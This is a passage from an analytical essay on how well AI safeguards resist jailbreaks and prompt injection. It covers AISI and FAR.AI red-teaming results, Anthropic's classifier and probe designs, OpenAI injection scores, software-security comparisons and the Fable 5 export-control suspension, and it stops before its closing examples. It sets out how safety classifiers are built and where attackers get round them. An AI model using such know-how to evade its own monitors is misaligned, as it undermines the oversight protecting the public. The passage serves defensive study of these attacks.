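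OpenAI does not list AISI among the testers of Astra's safeguards. As of November 25, 2026, AISI's blog listed no safeguard test of Astra or any later model. AISI had published a study of Astra in September, but it was about unsanctioned attacks by the model itself. The claim that AISI has broken every system it tested is therefore not evidence about the model OpenAI considers its most robust.

Other recent releases vary widely in how well they resist attacks. OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, although the new models themselves refused far more of the attacks in OpenAI's tests. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly but up to 99.4% under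 attack. The security company Gray Swan tested resistance to injected instructions, which is a different problem from jailbreaking. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% on Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% on an Nvidia model, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*. A forecast based only on the best-defended systems will be much more optimistic than one based on everything on the market.

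### Why progress is hard to establish

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. This is a reason to doubt reported gains.

Anyone can check whether an attack on an image classifier produced a wrong label, but whether an attack on a chatbot produced a harmful answer is a matter of judgment. Researchers first searched answers for set phrases and later asked another language model to grade them. Even people struggle with this, because without expert knowledge they often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

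Attacks on language models also have no natural limit. With images, the 8/255 limit made sense because a larger change might alter the correct label. A chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the user types, so there is no similar reason to limit what an attacker can type. Researchers therefore have no simple shared problem on which to compare defenses.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale resembles CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, and is open for comment until December 21, 2026. A jailbreak scores zero to three on each of four criteria: how much capability it gives an attacker beyond what other tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy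 it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scale should help developers decide what to fix first, but it won't measure progress over many years, because the comparison with other tools shifts as those tools improve.

The problem is harder to solve for text than for images, partly because text comes in separate units. An attacker can make a pixel 3% brighter but can't make a word 3% more like another word, so gradients are a poor guide to which change will work. Harm also has no formula that an automated search could maximize. Rando and colleagues give these as reasons why automated searches still do worse than human attackers. The lack of strong automated attacks also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs many of them. Developers have instead trained models against known attacks, added classifiers, or randomly altered inputs, but nobody can formally state how much protection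 any of these provides.

This part of their argument may be going out of date. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI now uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train its models against prompt injection. Better automated attacks are dangerous if misused, but defenders can also train their models against them.

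Jailbreak attacks and defenses are also hard to evaluate. Rando and colleagues point out that many automatic graders count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. An attacker may fool the grader, and a defense that works much like the grader can score nearly perfectly without being effective. Testers also have to measure usefulness, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. Outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a commercial model if its developer has changed it without notice.

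Cyberattacks allow a firmer test, because a task either gets done or doesn't. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialized chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Without blocking, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the attack hardly reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, and after further repairs it completed none. The measurement is precise but covers only one attack, and AISI found others within hours. A developer can show that it has fixed a particular vulnerability much more easily than it can show how many remain.

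### Objections to the pessimistic reading

One of the four alternative views that Rando and colleagues list is that the new problems look harder because researchers now work on real security instead of toy problems. Researchers could have set simple limits for language models too, such as allowing an attacker to change only a few words, but they mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues agree that showing a real danger is worthwhile even when nobody can define it precisely. But for scientific progress they want narrow, measurable problems, and they argue that a field that can't solve those is unlikely to solve the broader ones.

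Jailbreaks might also be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier has to apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole and never to a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Some researchers hope to block harmful behavior by detecting its traces in a model's internal activity. Rando and colleagues note that similar detectors for altered images looked promising until stronger attacks beat them. This is a good reason to be cautious about the classifiers that monitor internal activity in GPT-5.6 and Astra, though OpenAI uses them alongside other safeguards.

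Others argue that a perfect model is unnecessary if the layers around it make failure rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defenses, and secrecy about how they work, have clearly protected users. But they worry that complicated and secret systems are hard to test, and they point out that in other areas of security, keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches. OpenAI's decision to let AISI and private testers see inside its safeguards partly addresses this concern, but the public still has to rely on those testers and on what OpenAI chooses to publish.

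The reply to the remaining view, that progress is already happening, depends on the difference between the average case and the worst case. Suppose 500 of 1,000 known attacks work on an old model and only five of them work on its successor. The average success rate has fallen from 50% to 0.5%, but anyone who knows one of those five can still jailbreak the new model. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, Rando and colleagues think the five remaining attacks matter more than the 495 that no longer work.

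A better average still helps against an attacker who doesn't know which attacks work. OpenAI reports that the share of prompt injections its models withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.9623¹⁰⁰, or about 98%, at the old rate and about 19% at the new one. After 1,000 attempts, it would be 88% at the new rate. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and companies can ban their accounts, but the calculation shows roughly how much an attacker's chance of success depends on the number of tries.

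The refusal rates in OpenAI's table are averages, while AISI's experts look for the worst case. Rando and colleagues claim that the worst case has barely improved, and AISI's results with GPT-5.6 Sol support that claim, at least for cyberattacks. AISI's results in biology are harder to reconcile with it, because the experts took far longer to find the worst case there.

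## Rising attack costs as evidence of continuing gains

Optimists about robustness claim that the best-defended language models have become much harder to break, through engineering that developers can continue. This can be true even if no one has built an unbreakable model. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and the most striking result concerns requests about biological weapons.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

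AISI's 40-fold figure compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert red-teamer took 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and over 7 hours on the later one. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the difference was in how long they took to find. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The comparison covers only two models and one domain, which is among the most heavily defended. The expert also spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a public attack, but the 7 hours inventing a new one. Without that public attack, the earlier system might also have taken hours to break. Still, a system that resists public attacks is safer against anyone who can copy an attack but can't invent one, which probably describes most people who would misuse a chatbot. AISI measured whether the systems complied,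 not whether a novice could have used the answers.

Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. Another 40-fold increase would have brought the time to about 280 hours within six months. AISI needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, although that jailbreak was for cyberattacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) called expert time a "pretty rough metric" and said he would have been very happy if someone had told him six months earlier that a jailbreak would take his team seven hours.

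### How a safety classifier is trained

AISI links the progress to the extra layers of defense that several companies have added. Anthropic has published the most detail about one of them, a set of safety classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explained how the company builds them:

1. Developers write a "constitution", which is a list in plain language of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
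2. A language model that has no training in refusing writes requests and answers for every category on the list, both permitted and forbidden.
3. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. Developers train two classifiers on the results. They add harmless requests written by contractors, so that the classifiers learn to leave ordinary questions alone.
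5. When someone uses the chatbot, the input classifier checks the request. The output classifier checks the answer as it appears, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

The translated examples address the weakness that let a pupil get around the homework tutor by asking in Welsh. Developers can also respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new training data, which is quicker than collecting real examples of misuse.

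Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded version of Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to the unguarded model's.

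One participant seemed to have succeeded, but Sharma and colleagues traced this to a programming error in the software around the output classifier. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power and tested it against 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers running. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

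The designers ran these attacks themselves, and the history of image defenses is a reason to discount such results. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days, but over the last two days four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

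Participants had two advantages over real attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and repaired the weaknesses. Even under these favorable conditions, it took hundreds of people, averaging about 11 hours each, to produce one clear universal jailbreak. A pass-or-fail record would leave out that effort and list the system only as broken.

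### Better protection for less computation

Anthropic continued to test the design and found a structural weakness. One classifier checked only the request and the other checked only the answer, so attackers could disguise both so that each looked harmless on its own. These disguises tended to make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this loss offers little reassurance, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces capability less.

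They made three changes. They first replaced the pair of classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. This made attacks harder but used 50% more computation. To reduce that, they then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to the larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because an alarm led to a closer look, not a refusal.

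The last change was to replace the smaller classifier with a *linear probe*, which uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe's estimate of the probability that a conversation is harmful is

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of the model's internal activity at that point, *w* is a learned weight for each number in the list, *b* is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability. The model has to compute *a* anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

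Training the probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations open with the same chemistry question and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so that it could score the opening as harmless and flag the danger later. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not block an answer.

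In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system averages their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Red-teamers then attacked all four designs. In the table, a flaw is serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Computation is shown relative to the 2025 design.

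| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Computation | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

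The evidence for improved robustness comes from a small number of flaws. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced about 3.7 serious flaws on average. If attempts were independent, testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the 2025 design's rate, which is somewhat stronger evidence. The designs also protected different versions of Claude, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way.

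The reduction in computation is much clearer. The final system needs 3.5% of the computation of the 2025 design and appears to protect at least as well, so a developer has less reason to leave any traffic unguarded. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions, and the one serious flaw took 30 hours to find. But the bounty hunters may not have been the strongest attackers available. Nobody in the program had found a universal jailbreak for the preceding design either, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

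A developer can also make a model more robust by having it refuse more requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. OpenAI admits that this can get in the way of harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Such a gain partly shifts the burden from the developer to its customers. However, OpenAI reports that Astra handled more harmful requests safely than GPT-5.6 and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones.

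### The same attacks against every developer

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI can't show how one company's safeguards compare with another's. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested several companies' leading models for FAR.AI in June and July 2026 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

The group collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in hundreds of millions of ways. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened each attack on 8 requests per domain, tried those that passed on 24 more, and ran only the best on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on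 at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

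More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and almost half were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None worked on Anthropic's or OpenAI's model, although both companies face the same attackers and build on broadly similar technology. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. This is the best evidence that engineering can improve jailbreak robustness, because the same attacks produced results that differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

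The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit, since a search that finds nothing can't establish an average cost. If 0.3% of combinations worked, 1,000 random tries would still find none about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The dollar figures also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so Timm and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare models, not as real prices.

The more serious limitation is that the researchers fixed every attack in advance. They left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses because these cost much more to run, but they acknowledge that such methods can work well against the most robust models. AISI's experts could adjust their attacks and found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI had blocked the cheap, public attacks on Sol by July, but a skilled team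 with inside information could still find new ones.

Grading errors probably didn't affect the ranking. People checked 600 responses and found that the automatic graders had reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the cases where there was none and missed 23.6% of the real ones, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini may be higher. The graders didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. Jailbreaks used to make models noticeably less capable, as two of them did to Claude Opus 4, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models improve.

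The leaderboard also can't measure progress among the leaders, because the tests found no universal jailbreaks in the two leading models or in their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For SpaceXAI, the trend was mixed. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had a similar number or more in each of the other domains.

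FAR.AI argues that the weaker developers could fix these flaws with defenses that their competitors have already described publicly. If so, the technical half of an engineered-systems trajectory is partly in place for this class of attack. The other half, a way to impose remedies on every developer as aviation regulators do in their industry, is missing. In July 2026, two of the four largest developers were selling models without protections that the other two had been using for about a year.

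### Prompt injection

OpenAI has published a longer series of results for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. The results come from two tests, each with a perfect score of 1. One hides instructions in material from *connectors*, which link a chatbot to outside services such as email. The other hides stronger attacks of the same kind in search results or in the output of other software that the model calls.

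| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search and function-calling | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | not reported | 0.910 |

Both tests consist of known attacks, so a perfect score means that those attacks have stopped working. It does not measure how the model would do against an attacker who has studied it. Still, the gains on the harder test are large and consistent, with the failure rate falling from 58% to 9% over the series. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.946, better than Sol, so users did not have to buy the most capable model to benefit.

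OpenAI dropped both tests when it released Astra, because recent models score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. It now relies on GPT-Red, which it also uses in training, so Gray Swan's outside test is a useful check. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its competitions in early 2026 and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on.

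This is a fall of about two-thirds between models released two months apart, on a measure that allows for persistence. But 8.5% is about one scenario in twelve, and some of the scenarios involved stealing data or moving money without permission. The attacks also predated Astra, so nobody had designed them to beat it.

Gains against prompt injection may not carry over to jailbreaks. While the injection scores were rising, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its safeguards, resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. The company called these results provisional because it was still revising the test. Until Astra, most of the improvement against jailbreaks seems to have come from the classifiers and monitoring around the model.

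### Where the gains stop

The AISI team found that a single model could resist jailbreaks well in one domain and poorly in the rest. According to Davies, one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This helps explain why companies can report excellent results just before someone posts an offensive answer from the same model on social media.

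Companies have concentrated on biology because of the potential harm, but AISI suggests that biology may also be easier to protect. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a classifier can block such requests without annoying many users. Cyber requests are harder to filter, because a request to find a flaw in a program might come from a criminal or from the programmer who wants to fix it. This may partly explain why AISI kept finding cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the 40-fold gain came from a favorable domain, and forecasters shouldn't expect it to repeat everywhere.

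The time needed to break a model varies almost as much between developers as between domains. Davies's team needed about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models and about 5 hours to break others. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defenses, and found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Closed models can also lose some of their protection if the developer lets customers retrain them or use them without certain safeguards. The one approach that might still work in a downloadable model is to leave dangerous material out of its training data, so that attackers have no dangerous knowledge to extract. AISI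 reports early evidence that this can work, but it is unclear how precisely developers can remove harmful knowledge while keeping useful knowledge.

The unevenness limits how much the best safeguards can achieve. Someone refused by Claude can try Grok, and someone refused by every closed model can download a slightly less capable open one. AISI argues that strong defenses on the leading models still provide what it calls an "adaptation buffer". A new capability appears first in a few expensive systems, and while those systems are well defended, governments and companies can prepare for it to become available to anyone. In December 2025 AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If open models keep arriving at that interval without working safeguards, the buffer for any given capability will last less than a year, however many hours an expert would need to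 break the leading models.

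## What software security's own record shows

One can accept software security as the reference class for AI robustness without assuming, as optimists and pessimists both tend to, that the comparison implies a bad outlook. Attackers still find new flaws in software all the time, but engineers have made some products much harder to attack, and in at least one large product they have greatly reduced a whole class of flaws. A forecaster who starts from this record should therefore expect flaws to persist while some defenses improve a great deal.

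### Why the counts keep rising

Most claims about software's security record rest on CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the entries in a public catalog of known flaws. The catalog opened in 1999 with 321 entries (CVE Program, 2020). It published 17,309 in 2019 and 18,395 in 2020 (CVE Program, 2021). Another common measure is the number of *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available.

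| Year | CVEs published | Zero-days known to have been exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 25,000 | 63 |
| 2023 | about 29,000 | 100 |
| 2024 | about 40,000 | 78 |
| 2025 | 48,185 | 90 |

The 2025 CVE count comes from The Stack, a technology news site. Google compiles the zero-day counts. The 2022 figure comes from ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), and the later ones come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). A year earlier, Google had reported lower figures for 2023 and 2024, 98 and 75, so the 2025 figure may also rise as investigators discover older attacks.

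CVEs nearly doubled in three years, while zero-days rose and fell without a clear trend. The gap has probably widened in 2026. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the US government's vulnerability database had recorded 45,207 flaws by July 27 and was on pace to roughly double the 2025 total. But a constant daily rate would give about 79,000 for the year, 65% more than in 2025. FIRST, an association of security response teams, projected a lower total (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

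More CVEs don't have to mean less secure software. As a rough model,

flaws published in a year = lines of code × flaws per line × share of those flaws that somebody finds and publishes

The number of CVEs published in a year depends on the amount of code, the number of flaws per line, and the share of flaws that researchers publish. Only flaws per line measures how insecure the code is. Suppose a company has 10 million lines of code with 20 flaws per million lines, and researchers publish 10% of the flaws in a year, which makes 20 CVEs. A year later the company has 12 million lines with 15 flaws per million, but better tools let researchers publish 30%. The count rises to 54, although the code has fewer flaws per line and fewer in total (180 instead of 200).

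The number of CVEs is also an imprecise count of vulnerabilities. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, estimates that at least 4,000 of the CVEs published in 2025 do not describe distinct vulnerabilities. Some researchers "farm" CVEs by requesting a new one for each near-identical copy of a hobby program, and nobody checks. The Linux kernel team began assigning its own CVEs in 2024, on the principle that any bug might be a security bug. The catalog also misses many flaws, including over 116,000 in the commercial database that Jericho describes.

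Some of the persistence is real, however. The Stack counts over 8,000 cross-site scripting flaws among the 2025 CVEs, mostly in add-ons for the website software WordPress. Elspood kept finding this flaw on the client's website, and developers have known for decades how to avoid it.

Zero-days are closer to actual harm, but Google can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days it counted in 2025, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser hardening is working, though they think attackers have also become better at hiding. Attackers have turned to business software and network equipment, which made up a record 48%. Better defenses can also raise the count, because they can force attackers to chain several flaws together, and each flaw is counted separately. Several attacks on phones in 2025 needed three or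 more.

### Whether flaws run out

If a program contains a fixed number of flaws, every fix should leave fewer for attackers to find. Eric Rescorla tested this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and many customers are slow to install fixes, so he argued that searching is worthwhile only if it noticeably reduces the number of flaws left. He used dated records from a US government database to check whether people found flaws in a program less often as it aged. He found no clear evidence that the supply of flaws was shrinking, even though he mostly chose assumptions that favored searching.

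A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter used better data in *Milk or Wine*, a study of whether software becomes more or less secure with age. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. For each of 140 reported vulnerabilities, they worked out from the code's history which version had introduced it. This let them separate old flaws from those that arrived with new code, which a simple count over time cannot do.

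Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 62% were already present in the first version studied. People reported these old flaws less often over time, and the decline was statistically significant but slow. Half of the old flaws found during the study took at least 2.6 years to find. At the end of the study, 61% of the lines of code were unchanged from the first version, so even a mature system consisted largely of old code that contained old flaws.

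The two results can be reconciled. Flaws in a fixed body of code do seem to run out slowly, but programmers keep adding code, and flaws in the new code can hide the improvement when all flaws are counted together. The OpenBSD result could also mean that people searched the old code less. Ozment and Schechter could date the flaws but couldn't measure how hard anyone had looked for them.

### How Android reduced a whole class of flaws

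Google's Android is the clearest case of engineers removing a cause of security flaws instead of repairing its effects. Its most common serious flaws were *memory-safety* errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The older languages C and C++ leave programmers to avoid these errors themselves, while memory-safe languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically. Google left most of its old code alone and shifted new development toward the safer languages.

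Jeffrey Vander Stoep and his colleagues reported the results in posts on Google's security blog between 2022 and 2025:

| Year | Memory-safety flaws as a share of Android's vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | below 20% |

The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Google achieved this without rewriting the old code, and the OpenBSD study helps explain how. Old flaws slowly run out as people find and fix them, so the total has to fall once programmers stop adding new ones.

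The rest of the industry has moved more slowly. Memory-safety flaws still made up about 35% of the zero-days Google counted across all products in 2025. David C described SQL injection as rare on websites, but Charrier and colleagues found it common in the web-facing equipment that businesses use to run their networks. By 2025, engineers had known how to prevent both kinds of flaw for many years, so the flaws persist largely because the remedies haven't been adopted. Prompt injection is harder to fix, because nobody has found a way to make language models reliably separate instructions from data.

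### AI bug-finding in 2026

If old flaws run out slowly because people search slowly, faster searching should exhaust them sooner. A large-scale test of this became possible in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave selected partners access so they could fix their products first.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of them. Cyber Daily (2026) reports that Firefox received 61 security fixes in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, and that Mozilla credited the jump to its work with Anthropic. Google's Chrome had 378 CVEs by mid-May, compared with 194 in all of 2025. In June, large vendors and open-source projects published around 1,550 CVEs of high or critical severity, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress. That was more than three times the monthly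 record before the announcement.

Some of the year's growth had causes other than AI. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) attributes more than half of the rise in CVEs to GitHub, which was adding open-source flaws that it had already listed elsewhere. But this cannot explain the June figure, because Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts GitHub only for flaws in GitHub's own products.

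AI has clearly increased the number of known flaws, but it is harder to tell whether it is depleting the total. Gamblin writes that Anthropic's models found 22 of the vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and that a newer model found 271 old ones that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Those fixes are real progress. But the second search found far more than the first, so the first had evidently not come close to finding every flaw, and a still stronger model might find more. If the flaws were running out, later searches would find fewer of them even when the searchers were at least as good, and the Firefox figures don't yet show this.

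Flaws also have to be fixed after they are found. By May 22, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had identified more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity bugs, not all of them public. Help Net Security argues that the bottleneck is now people, because AI can find flaws faster than analysts can check them and arrange repairs. The US standards agency NIST had already stopped trying to analyze every CVE in full, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). If attackers get similar tools before the repairs are finished, a period of rapid discovery could be more dangerous than the years before it, even if the software ends up safer.

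### The Fable 5 suspension

The question of how closely fixing a jailbreak resembles fixing software became political in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Within three days, Amazon researchers had found a prompting method that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the matter to senior officials. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, says it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

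On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either version, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

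Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published the order or its reasons, so the government's case comes mostly from officials speaking to the press. Their main concern was that hostile actors could use a jailbreak to reach capabilities that no other public model had. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. They also said Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Semafor reported that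 the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had.

Anthropic disputed almost all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had demanded the model's withdrawal within 90 minutes without giving details, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Amodei argued that Amazon's bypass was narrow. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

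This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It doesn't show how much more the technique could have unlocked, which matters even if the examples themselves did little harm. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, whereas officials told Fox Business it exposed all of them. Neither side has published enough for outsiders to tell which account is right.

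Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to detect the behavior in Amazon's report, and said that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It said the model might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8, so users get a lower-quality answer instead of none. Anthropic also said that US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

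The Commerce Department let a group of US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credits Anthropic with taking steps to address the risks and agreeing to look for new ones. Fable 5 returned on July 1, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The suspension, prompted by a jailbreak, had lasted almost three weeks, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was.

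### Severity scores for jailbreaks

Software engineers have long rated flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each a score from 0 to 10 based on factors such as how complex an attack must be and what access the attacker needs first. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from "informational" to "critical". The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework followed in November with four similar criteria, and Tom's Hardware called the two documents "strikingly similar".

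The Forum's four criteria fall into two groups. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely people are to use it. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. A few examples show how the zero-to-three scale works:

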